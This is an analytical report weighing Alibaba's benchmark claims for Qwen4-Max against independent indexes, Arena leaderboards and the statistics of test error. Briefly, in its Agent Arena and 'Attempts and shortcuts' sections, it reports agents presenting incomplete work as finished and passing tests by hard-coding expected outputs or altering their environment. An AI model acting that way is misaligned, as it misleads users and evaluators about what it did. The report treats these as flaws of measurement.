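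Terminal-Bench matters much less in a comparison with the leaders. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 65.2% on it, 17.2 points more than Qwen4-Max. That difference accounts for 1.7 of the 17 index points between the two models, and the other eight evaluations account for about 15.

The same calculation gives an upper limit for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra have the three best Terminal-Bench scores, and the lowest of the three is 64.1%. Fable 5.2 can't have scored higher than that, so the test accounts for at most 1.6 of the 22 points between Fable 5.2 and Qwen4-Max. A better Terminal-Bench score could have put Qwen4-Max level with Kimi, but it would hardly have changed the gap to the top score.

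Kimi's results give some idea of where a model with a total in the forties falls behind. In October it was 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58. Four tests account for nearly all of that:

| Evaluation | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.75 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
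| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

The four contributions add up to about 11.5 points, so the other five tests must roughly cancel out. Only about a quarter of the gap comes from FrontierCode. The largest part comes from science, where the American models are far ahead of Kimi even on command-line agent tasks. Kimi's skill with a terminal evidently isn't enough when the work also requires scientific knowledge.

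Qwen4-Max may not have the same weaknesses, but its total means it loses many points to the leaders on tests other than Terminal-Bench. Even if it matched Opus 5.5's 46% on FrontierCode, it would get only 11.7 of its 43 points from the coding group. The total therefore doesn't settle the coding claim, but it does show that Qwen4-Max is less capable than Fable 5.2 overall.

Raschka points out that a model's total score on the index can depend on its training data, post-training, tools and reasoning settings as well as its architecture. The nine-point gain over Qwen3.8-Max therefore doesn't measure how well Alibaba's new architecture works.

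### The Vals Index

Vals AI tests models mainly on professional work. Schock says its index covers finance, law and tax, while AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Vals Index*, a wiki entry and a weaker source, says it ranges from software engineering to financial analysis. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus*, from February 2026, lists results on a coding test, Vibe Code Bench, as well as on CaseLaw, CorpFin, Finance Agent, MortgageTax and several academic tests. Not all of these necessarily count towards the index.

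Qwen4-Max scores 63.20% on the Vals Index and 43 on the Artificial Analysis index. The Vals Index combines accuracy on several tests into one percentage, and higher is better. The two scores can't be compared directly because a percentage on the Vals Index has no fixed relation to a point on the Artificial Analysis index.

Qwen4-Max ranked 11th, the highest of any Chinese model, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026), which relays figures from the technology site Wccftech. The average test took about 65 minutes and cost $9.33, so the index probably includes long tasks in which the model works as an agent.

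The lead over Kimi is only 0.68 percentage points. In February, Vals AI gave Qwen 3.5 Plus a margin of error of about two points on the index. If the November scores have similar margins, the lead is too small to establish which of the two is the best Chinese model on the Vals Index.

A tie would fit the Artificial Analysis results fairly well, since the two models are also close together there once Terminal-Bench is excluded. Kimi's biggest advantage is in command-line work, which would count for less in an index devoted largely to finance, law and tax. Both testers may therefore be measuring the models correctly and ranking them differently because they chose different tasks.

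Qwen4-Max also scores higher than its predecessor here. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* lists the August version of that model at 56.52%, which would make the improvement 6.7 points if the index did not change in between. The index does seem to have changed earlier in the year. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 57.60% in February, slightly more than Qwen3.8-Max did in August, and Alibaba's newer flagship is unlikely to have been the worse model. The February tests also cost an average of $0.31 and took less than ten minutes, which suggests that Vals AI later moved to longer and harder tasks.

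The older Qwen3.8-Max's results varied so widely between tests that a law firm and a software company could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about it. It came first of 23 models on the Access to Justice Benchmark, with 76.37%, and last of 48 on another test, with 28.57%.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to put scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so models can be compared even if they haven't been run on all the same tests. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* covers Alibaba's flagship from September 2025, two generations or more before Qwen4-Max. That model scored 142, compared with 173 for the best model on the index.

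Qwen3-Max ranked 13th of 139 models when Alibaba released it. It has since fallen to 112th of 242, tied with five others, although the model has not become any worse. Qwen4-Max was 11th on the Vals Index in mid-November 2026, and its rank will probably also drop as other companies release new models. Qwen3-Max's result is not evidence about Qwen4-Max's ability.

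## Rankings on Arena's leaderboards

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI score models on fixed tasks. Arena, which began as a University of California, Berkeley project called Chatbot Arena, relies on its users' judgments. When Qwen4-Max launched, Arena ranked it sixth for web development, compared with 11th on the Vals Index.

### From votes to ratings

On WebDev, Arena's web-development leaderboard, a user asks for something, such as a booking page for a small hotel, and two unnamed models each build it. The user picks the better result, and Arena then reveals the names. Votes cast when the names are visible don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

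Willison, in *WebDev Arena*, called the original version of the leaderboard a benchmark of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three common tools for building web pages. The leaderboard now covers front-end work more generally, including tasks in which a model works over many steps and uses tools. By 19 June 2026, it had 391,241 votes on 90 models (Arena, 2026).

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength, s, and predicts that model A will win s_A / (s_A + s_B) of its comparisons with model B. On the chess scale, a model with rating R has strength s = 10^(R/400). A model with a 74-point lead is therefore about 1.53 times as strong as its opponent and should win 1.53/2.53, or about 60%, of their comparisons.

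Arena fits its statistical model to all the votes at once, by finding the ratings that make those votes most likely. A win over a highly rated model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. Each leaderboard has its own ratings, so a WebDev score can't be compared with a score for general conversation.

### Web development

Qwen4-Max entered WebDev provisionally with 1750 points, 74 more than the September version of Qwen3.8-Max. It also ranked sixth on Image-to-WebDev, where the request includes an image, with a gain of 35 points. That gain is modest and means voters should prefer the new model about 55% of the time.

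By 22 November, Qwen4-Max had slipped three places to ninth on WebDev, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its rating had barely changed, but GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol had entered above it.

These are the ratings for that week, except that Fable 5.1's figures come from the IT之家 digest for the week before. The last column applies the formula to the gap in ratings.

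| Model (effort setting) | Rating | Votes | Expected share of wins for Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 1824 ±16 | 2,042 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1819 ±11 | 4,952 | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1764 ±8 | 9,391 | 48% |
| Qwen4-Max (xhigh) | 1751 ±16 | 1,797 | — |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1742 ±8 | 9,800 | 51% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | 1683 ±9 | 6,022 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (September version) | 1674 ±6 | 25,449 | 61% |

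Qwen4-Max's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is far larger than the margins of error, but its nine-point lead over Fable 5.1 is not. If the errors are independent, that lead has a margin of about 18 points, so either model could be better. It is unclear whether Alibaba's headline claim rests on this ranking. If it does, the ranking supports the part about Kimi but not the part about Fable 5.1.

The exact rank is also uncertain. Arena publishes a "rank spread" alongside it, the range of positions that the margins of error allow. Qwen4-Max's rating could be anywhere from 1735 to 1767. Its rank could be as low as about 12th but no higher than third, because only Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have rating ranges entirely above its own.

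Early ratings call for caution because they can change, as happened with Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. In September, 杨 reported that the update to the model had raised its rating by 22 points to 1691 and put it first. It was fourth by 7 September, according to IT之家, and 20th by 22 November. New competitors explain much of the fall in rank, but the rating also dropped to 1674, while the older version stayed at about 1670. This reduced the 22-point improvement to four points, which is within the margins of error.

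A similar correction would leave Qwen4-Max well ahead of Kimi and of its own predecessor. It would put it behind Fable 5.1.

### Agent Arena

Agent Arena ranks models on longer tasks and doesn't use pairwise votes. A user gives an agent some work, such as debugging a program or researching a market, and Arena picks the main model at random. Otherwise, people might give their hardest tasks to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse.

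Arena then looks for signs of how the session went. When the ranking began in June, Arena (2026) described five such signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained about it;
- whether the agent fixed its mistakes when the user pointed them out;
- how quickly it recovered from errors at the command line;
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

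For each signal, Arena estimates the difference that the model makes:

effect of model M = average outcome with M − average outcome across all models

Suppose users confirm success on 60% of tasks with one model and on 50% with the average model. The first model's effect on that signal is +10 percentage points. Its "net improvement" is the average of its effects on all the signals, and this determines its rank.

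Qwen4-Max ranked 14th at launch, reportedly above Claude Sonnet 5.5. That comparison must be with Sonnet at a lower effort setting, probably the "high" version that Arena had added on 12 November, because Sonnet at its max setting had ranked fourth the week before, with a net improvement of 16.07%. Qwen4-Max never came close to that result.

By 22 November, Qwen4-Max was 18th on Agent Arena with 7.3%. It was still the highest-ranked Chinese model, ahead of Tencent's Hy4 at 6.09% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 3.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 had 19.12% and Fable 5.2 had 27.44%. The best American models are much further ahead of Qwen4-Max on Agent Arena than on WebDev, where voters ranked it close to several of the leading ones.

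IT之家 also gives Qwen4-Max a "confirmed success rate" of 8.87%. This figure is the model's effect on how often users confirmed success, which they did more often with Qwen4-Max than with an average model. It can't be the share of tasks Qwen4-Max completed, since the top-ranked model has only 22.91% on the same measure.

The fall from 14th to 18th has at least two possible causes. Gemini 4 Neon and the two GPT-6.2 models entered above Qwen4-Max, and the scoring changed on 18 November. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Arena's announcements, records that Arena dropped the signal for nonexistent tools because leading models now rarely make that mistake. Arena also began anchoring scores to a set of established models, so a model's score no longer drops just because better competitors raise the average.

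Arena had already revised two other signals. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that the old steerability measure, which tracked how well an agent follows corrections, gave a model no credit for getting things right the first time. The old command-line measure had the same flaw because it covered only sessions in which something went wrong. Both fixes came before Qwen4-Max's release, so they don't affect its launch rank, but they make comparisons with Agent Arena scores from the summer unreliable.

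### What users can judge

According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a good web-development rating reflects whatever skills help a model create an appealing application that works as the user intended. These skills are worth measuring because a company that wants a quick prototype or a landing page cares about the same things as the voters, and few fixed tests capture them.

A vote is much weaker evidence of how well a model works on a large codebase. Someone comparing two booking pages probably won't check what happens when two guests book the last room at the same moment, or whether the code exposes guests' card details. In an existing project, a change can also break a feature that the user never opens. FrontierCode penalises that heavily, but it may not lower a model's score on WebDev.

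Votes on Arena's general text leaderboard hardly distinguish between some models. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and the much older Claude Opus 4.6 both had 1503 points. Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though K3.1 Pro is newer and scores much higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Most everyday requests are presumably easy enough for both models being compared to answer well, so voters choose based on tone or layout. Scores on the WebDev leaderboard are more spread out, so this problem is less serious there.

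Agent Arena covers longer and more realistic work, but most of it isn't coding. Of the 160,480 tasks in one week, 17.5% were writing code and 8.9% were debugging it. The rest included research, planning and making documents, so a model could be excellent at repairing software and still rank 18th.

It also relies heavily on users noticing mistakes. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't spot the missing part may mark the task as a success. Arena acknowledged this problem in November, when it changed its separate index of agents' honesty and obedience so that language models review every sampled session in full, because relying on users to object had missed failures.

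Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists two additions from July, a factual-accuracy ranking and Fullstack Code Arena. Fullstack tasks include databases, logins and deployment, so they are closer to professional software development than building a single web page is.

### Private testing and other criticisms

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper from April 2025. Willison (2025) lists its authors' affiliations as Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford, Waterloo and the University of Washington. Cohere has a stake in the dispute because its models compete on Arena. The paper's main complaint was that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

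Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score can inflate its rating, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions, each with a margin of ±16 points, like Qwen4-Max's. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about eight points, and the highest-scoring version will be rated about 12 points too high on average. An error of that size could reverse the order of Qwen4-Max and Fable 5.1, but it couldn't produce the 68-point lead over Kimi.

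Fresh votes after the release remove the luck, but not the advantage of having found the version that voters like best, which may not be the most accurate one. Something similar happened with Llama 4, where Meta's high-scoring entry was a version customised for human preference rather than the one whose weights people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its policies.

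Arena still allows private testing of several variants. It argues that companies always try many versions behind closed doors, and that testing them on Arena lets the public influence which one comes out. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets limits:

- A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is listed.
- If Arena collected votes before the release, the score stays "preliminary" until there are enough new ones.
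- A company that publishes an early score must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the released model turns out to be different.

These rules deal with lucky scores and switched models, but they don't show how many versions a company tried. Arena shares the results of anonymous tests only with the company itself, so outsiders can't know from the leaderboard whether Alibaba tested one version of Qwen4-Max or twenty.

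Arena's 30 April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a company choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The current policy omits that option and any mention of showing new or leading models more often. It also now requires models to be available globally. Both versions permit testing several variants.

Another criticism concerns uneven numbers of votes. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reported that the Bradley-Terry method was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and that it could otherwise make a newer model look too strong. Qwen4-Max had 1,797 votes, against 25,449 for the September version of its predecessor. Arena says it reweights the data so that showing one model more often than another doesn't bias the ratings. However,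 reweighting can't make a small sample more precise, and the early rating of Qwen3.8-Max turned out to be too high.

Arena has another reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks, because it sells evaluations to them. It also shares conversations from tests of unreleased models to help the companies improve them. A company can use these conversations to train a model on the kinds of requests that Arena's voters make, which could raise the model's WebDev rating without making it any better at maintaining a large program.

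## How test conditions and chance affect a score

The outside rankings mostly used different tests from Alibaba's, so a low rank doesn't show that any of Alibaba's scores is wrong. Comparing the same model's scores on a test that both sides ran is a more direct check. On one such test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the scores agree almost exactly.

### The same test, different testers

| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Alibaba's figure | Artificial Analysis' figure | Moonshot's figure |
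|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 48.5 | 48 | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.6 | 64.1 at most | 66.4 |

Opus 5.5 isn't among the top three on Artificial Analysis' chart, so its score is at most 64.1, the third-best result.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses a three-attempt design in which one pass is worth about half a point, so Alibaba's 48.5 and the rounded 48% that Schock reports differ by the equivalent of one pass at most. Outsiders can evidently get Alibaba's advertised result from the paid service, without a special version of the model or a secret harness.

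This makes it unlikely that Alibaba invented its scores wholesale. It is weaker evidence about the tests that Qwen4-Max won, because a company that wanted to exaggerate probably wouldn't start with a test its model loses by 19 points. The match is also closer than the method can guarantee, because an agent doesn't take the same steps every time and two honest runs of a test this size could easily differ by two or three points. Chance could therefore have hidden the effect of a difference in test conditions.

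The agreement on the rivals' scores may mean very little, because Alibaba may have copied them from public pages. The decimals suggest this. A score of 67.2% is 133 passes in 198 attempts, and 59.6% is 118 in 198. With five runs or fewer, only three complete runs of the 66 tasks can produce either score. Only about a fifth of all scores with one decimal place fit three runs, so the chance of both fitting by accident is roughly one in 25. Either Alibaba used the same three-run design as Artificial Analysis or it took the numbers from there. If it took them, the two identical scores for Kimi come from a single measurement.

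Qwen4-Max's own score is different, since the token savings that 杨 reported mean that Alibaba must have run the test itself.

Quoting an outside score for a rival is legitimate and can be fairer than an in-house run, but the models in one chart may then have been tested under different conditions. Moonshot's 66.4 for Opus 5.5 may be an example. It is higher than any score Artificial Analysis could have measured for that model, and it is a possible average of five complete runs but not of one to four. Anthropic averages five runs on DeepSWE, so Moonshot may have quoted Anthropic's own result.

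Terminal-Bench is the only test for which both Alibaba and an independent source have reported a Qwen4-Max score. GYIBB's *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)*, a digest of user comments, quotes someone who places the model between Claude Sonnet and Opus 5.5 on four tests. Artificial Analysis runs versions of two of them, GDPval and AutomationBench, but the comment includes no scores. Later results may not help either, because the index has since moved to Terminal-Bench 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis, and a score on that version can't confirm or refute one on 4.0.

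### DeepSWE without an outside result

For DeepSWE v1.1, where Alibaba reported its narrow lead over Opus 5.5, the only score for Qwen4-Max seems to be Alibaba's. Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark, runs a public leaderboard with one harness for all models. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* collects those results together with the vendors' own, but its latest entries date from 9 November, a week before the launch. These are its figures for the main rivals, beside the two from Alibaba's chart:

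| Model | Score | Published by | Harness | Effort or runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 75.7 | Alibaba | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5 | Moonshot | Claude Code | Max effort |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3 | Anthropic | Not named | Average of five runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.2 | Alibaba | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | Datacurve | mini-swe-agent | Extra-high effort, four runs |

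All five models score within 1.6 points of each other, and the test conditions vary from row to row. Alibaba's claim to have beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro may rest on this test, where Qwen4-Max leads by 0.2 points, or about one extra pass across four complete runs.

The two scores in Alibaba's chart probably don't come from the same set-up. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, and within a range of one to five complete runs, only two or four runs can give 75.7% and only five can give 74.2%. This isn't conclusive, because testers sometimes leave out attempts that failed for technical reasons, but it fits the idea that Alibaba took the Opus score from another source.

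### Harness and limits

Datacurve's leaderboard runs every model in the mini-swe-agent harness, while Moonshot ran Kimi in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Using the same harness for every model makes them comparable, but one with more features may be closer to what developers use.

Choosing the harness after seeing the results is a bigger problem. LLM Reference notes that for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, Alibaba ran DeepSWE in both Claude Code and mini-swe-agent and reported the higher score. Alibaba disclosed this, but if two harnesses are equally good and chance moves each result by about three points (one standard deviation), the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average, which is more than Qwen4-Max's lead over Opus 5.5. It is unclear whether Alibaba did the same for Qwen4-Max.

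The gap between Alibaba's and Moonshot's Terminal-Bench scores for Opus 5.5 gives a rough idea of how much the whole set-up can affect a score. Harness, effort and luck may all have contributed to the gap, so it is closer to an upper limit on the harness's effect than a measurement of it. To measure that effect, a tester would have to change only the harness.

Time limits mainly hurt slow models. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.8-Max, the previous flagship, takes 43.3 minutes per index task, compared with a median of 11.7 minutes for comparable models. At 66 tokens per second, it would reach a 30-minute limit after about 119,000 tokens of output. Qwen4-Max needs about 39% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, according to Schock, so time limits should affect it less.

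A score also depends on how the tester counts these failures. According to Epoch AI, an agent on Datacurve's leaderboard fails a task if it runs out of time or exceeds its context window, but an attempt interrupted by a fault at the provider doesn't count. Vendors' tests also differ in the amount of context they allow. LLM Reference lists 256,000 tokens for Qwen3.8-Flash, 512,000 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash and a million for Meituan's LongCat-2.5.

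### Effort

Effort has the largest measured effect of any of these conditions. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its index at low effort and 58 at max, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. The spread was 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus 5.5 therefore scores eight points below Qwen4-Max at low effort and 15 points above it at max.

The effort setting seems to have a smaller effect on DeepSWE scores, but that effect is still many times Alibaba's reported lead. In Anthropic's July tests of one model, the score rose from 57.7 at low effort to 68.8 at maximum effort.

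A higher effort setting doesn't always raise a model's score. GPT-6 Astra got its best result on CritPt, the physics test in the index, at high effort rather than max.

It is unclear which effort setting Artificial Analysis used for Qwen4-Max. Users quoted by GYIBB complained that the firm's chart of score against cost had only one data point for the model, so they couldn't see how its results change with effort. The setting was probably xhigh, since that is the highest level Alibaba mentions and the one on Arena's lists, and Artificial Analysis usually leads with a model's top setting. If the firm used high instead, Qwen4-Max might score a few points more at xhigh. That could close the gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not the 22-point gap to Claude Fable 5.2.

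### Attempts and shortcuts

A score can rise with the number of attempts if the vendor counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. For example, a model might always solve 60 of 100 tasks, solve another 30 half the time and never solve the last ten. Its average pass rate on one try, or pass@1, is 75%. With four tries, it has a 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, chance of solving each of the 30 uncertain tasks. Its pass@4 is therefore about 88%, which is 13 points higher for the same model.

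Datacurve's headline DeepSWE score is pass@1 averaged over four runs, and Datacurve records pass@4 separately. A vendor's DeepSWE score is comparable with the leaderboard only if it is also pass@1.

An agent may also pass without doing the work. If a task asks for a program that calculates a table, but the script checks only the finished table, the agent can enter the expected numbers directly. Agreement between testers doesn't rule this out, because the same shortcut will pass again when another tester runs the same script.

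A June revision of DeepSWE offers some evidence on how much this matters. The new version grades only the code that the agent has committed (saved to the project's history), and does so in a clean environment, so nothing else the agent changed on its machine affects the result. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the notice announcing the revision, says that pass rates and the order of the models stayed close to those of the first version, so tampering with the machine can't have added much to the typical score. The comparison covered eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, but not Qwen4-Max, which didn't exist yet. A clean environment also doesn't stop an agent from writing code that merely satisfies the tests.

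### Sampling error

Even with identical conditions, a benchmark covers only a small sample of the tasks that people might give a model. A different sample would have produced a different score. For two models tested on separate samples of n tasks, the usual measure of this uncertainty is:

standard error of the difference = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ]

Here p_A and p_B are the two pass rates. With pass rates of 75.7% and 74.2%, the standard error is 6.1 points if each model attempts 100 tasks, and 5.8 points with DeepSWE's actual 113. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for Alibaba's 1.5-point lead runs from about −10 to +13 points. On this calculation, Opus 5.5 could easily be the better model.

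A much larger test could settle the matter. Testers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the "power") while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of tasks they need is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / d²

For a true difference, d, of 1.5 points, this gives about 13,000 tasks per model, or 115 times as many as DeepSWE has.

The formulas are too pessimistic for DeepSWE, though, because the models attempt the same tasks. If a batch of tasks happens to be hard, it lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference. Here is an invented result for one run of each model:

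| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A passes | 75 tasks | 11 tasks |
| Model A fails | 9 tasks | 18 tasks |

Model A passes 86 tasks and model B passes 84, a difference of 1.8 points. The 93 tasks on which they agree don't affect that difference, so the error depends on the other 20:

standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n = √[ 11 + 9 − 4/113 ] / 113 ≈ 4.0 points

Here b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one model passes. If the models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 42 tasks, and the error would return to 5.8 points. With 20 disagreements, the number of tasks needed to detect a 1.5-point difference falls from about 13,000 to about 6,200, which is still 55 times the size of the test.

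The actual overlap between Qwen4-Max and Opus 5.5 is unknown because it depends on which tasks each model passed, and Alibaba hasn't published its results task by task. If it did, anyone could do the paired calculation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* has such data for other models, with 36,289 individual results from 68 test subjects. The lab fits them with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that bases the chance of success on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Given one success and one failure not used in the fitting, the fitted model gives the success the higher probability about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from large differences in ability between the models, but it also suggests that the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them, which is when pairing helps.

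Repeated runs reduce the standard error further, but only the part that comes from an agent's luck on a given task. In the example, four runs of each model would halve the error from 4.0 to 2.0 points if all the disagreement were luck, but would leave it at 4.0 if it all reflected lasting differences in what the models can do. Alibaba's lead is smaller than one standard error in either case.

The margins of error on leaderboards can mislead developers who want to know how a model will perform on their own tasks. Datacurve's interval indicates how much a model's score on these 113 tasks would change if someone repeated the test. It doesn't include the added uncertainty from using different tasks.

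Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks from private company code, running each combination eight times per task, for 640 scored runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code solved 38.8%, or 31 of 80 attempts. The standard error would be 5.4 points if the attempts were independent, but about 15 points if the agent solved each of the ten tasks either every time or never. In that case, eight more runs of each task wouldn't reduce the error, but 70 more tasks would.

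Alibaba's loss to Kimi on Terminal-Bench is much less likely to be due to chance than its win on DeepSWE. For 66 tasks, a conservative formula that treats the two models' results as separate samples gives a standard error of 8.4 points. The 18.7-point gap to Kimi is more than twice that, and pairing and repeated runs would probably reduce the error. The 11.1-point gap to Opus 5.5 is only 1.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

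### Testing two models on one's own work

A team choosing between Qwen4-Max and another model can avoid most of these problems with a small test of its own:

1. Collect tasks from recent work, at least 50 if possible, and write an automatic check for each before running either model. Keep the checks where the agent can't read or change them.
2. Give both models the same tasks in the same harness, with the same time, step and context limits. If the team would really use each model in its own vendor's tool, test those pairs instead, and treat the result as a comparison of the pairs.
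3. Match the effort or the cost. Effort labels differ between companies, so it is usually easier to adjust the settings until the average bill per task is about the same.
4. Run every task at least three times with each model, alternating between them over the same few days in case a provider changes its service. Decide in advance how to count timeouts and technical faults.
5. For each task, subtract model B's pass rate from model A's. Average these differences, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. The 95% interval is roughly the average plus or minus two standard errors.

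The software for this is freely available. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* runs with a single command in the tool Harbor. Each task is a folder containing the agent's instructions, a description of the computing environment, and a file for settings such as the programming language and limits. A team can put its own tasks in the same format and run DeepSWE first to check that its set-up gives plausible scores.

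For example, suppose model A averages 70% over 60 tasks and model B averages 62%, and the task-by-task differences in score have a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error is 35/√60, or 4.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −1 to +17 points. Model A is probably better, but a tie is still possible. Halving the width of the interval would take about 240 tasks, which is worthwhile only if a difference of a few points would change the team's choice.

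## How the choice of tests and rivals affects the result

A company can publish only accurate scores and still give readers too high an opinion of its model. It decides which tests to run, which rivals to include and which results to mention first. It may also have trained the model on tasks very similar to those in the tests. Rerunning a test wouldn't reveal any of this, so the close match between Alibaba's Terminal-Bench score and the independent one doesn't rule it out.

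### Coding as a quarter of the index

Coding makes up 25% of the Artificial Analysis index, so a fairly good coding model can rank low overall. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode, the private coding test, beating Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its index total was 32 compared with Kimi's 46. Artificial Analysis gave it 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Kimi 34%, which accounts for about three points of the gap.

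Qwen4-Max narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE in Alibaba's chart, but Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index, 15 points more than Qwen4-Max. Terminal-Bench accounts for at most 1.6 of those points. The launch coverage didn't include Qwen4-Max's FrontierCode score, but even a zero would account for only 6.9 points. Coding explains at most 8.5 points of the gap, and at least 6.5 come from science, general knowledge and office work. If Qwen4-Max did as well as Kimi on FrontierCode, about ten points would come from outside coding.

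Qwen4-Max is almost certainly behind in coding too, at least as the index measures it. It would need 54% to 57% on FrontierCode to make up for its Terminal-Bench result and match Opus 5.5 across the coding group, and the best score any model had there in October was 46%.

The index's breadth is a poor explanation for Qwen4-Max trailing Kimi by three points. If Qwen4-Max matched Opus 5.5's 46% on FrontierCode, a very generous assumption, it would lead Kimi by about five points in coding and trail by five or six on everything else. Coding would then have to make up about 55% of the index before Qwen4-Max took the lead. If Qwen4-Max scored below about 38% on FrontierCode, it would trail Kimi in coding too, and giving coding more weight wouldn't help it.

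Factual recall may be one of the weak areas outside coding. About a fifth of the index depends on it. AA-Omniscience counts for 15%, and the half of the HLE-Diamond questions that test knowledge rather than reasoning counts for another 5%. The technology site The Decoder reported that Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, answered only about 31% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 40%, up from 23% for the model before it. At the current weights, an increase of that size lowers the index score by 0.85 points.

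Qwen4-Max may have improved on this, since Alibaba's tests of the base model showed the largest gain on knowledge texts. A developer who wants an agent to repair software may not care much whether it did, because the agent can look up most facts in the project's files.

### The rivals in the headline and the chart

The headline claim named two rivals, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bloomberg's report, in the copy on Deccan Chronicle, opens with Alibaba's claim to rival Anthropic and OpenAI in performance, but its sentence on coding benchmarks names no OpenAI model. That sentence also leaves out Opus 5.5, which led the Artificial Analysis index in October, and Fable 5.2, which had replaced Fable 5.1 a week earlier at a 20% lower price per token, according to Amplifying, a website that lists model prices.

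Claude Fable 5.1 was a weaker rival than its price might suggest. In October it was the most expensive of the ten highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis compared, at $13.04 per index task, but Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had both scored higher on the index earlier that month.

Alibaba set a higher standard for Qwen4-Max in its launch chart than in the headline. The chart included Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, and showed a rival ahead on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The reported line-up omits Fable 5.2 and all Google and Meta models, although Google's Gemini 4 Argon had ranked sixth on the index in October.

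The next table shows how much the choice of rival matters on three measures whose scores appear in earlier sections. A plus sign means Qwen4-Max is ahead.

| Rival | DeepSWE v1.1 | Arena's WebDev rating | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | — | +9 | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +1.4 | −73 | −22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +1.5 | −68 | −15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1.6 | −13 | −14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +68 | −3 |

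On DeepSWE, Qwen4-Max is slightly ahead of every rival with a known score, so comparing it with the newer Fable would not have changed the result. On the index, it is behind all of them. The choice of rival changes the outcome only on WebDev, where replacing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 turns a near tie into a clear loss. This matters to the headline only if Alibaba's claim came from WebDev, which is still uncertain.

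The choice of test therefore has more influence here than the choice of rival, and a company with many results can nearly always find a good one. If a model has only a one-in-ten chance of coming first on any given benchmark, its chance of winning at least one of 16 is:

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

This assumes that the results are independent, which they aren't quite. Still, one first place is weak evidence unless the company also publishes the results of tests where its model did not come first. Alibaba did publish those results, but the short claim that reached the news was selective.

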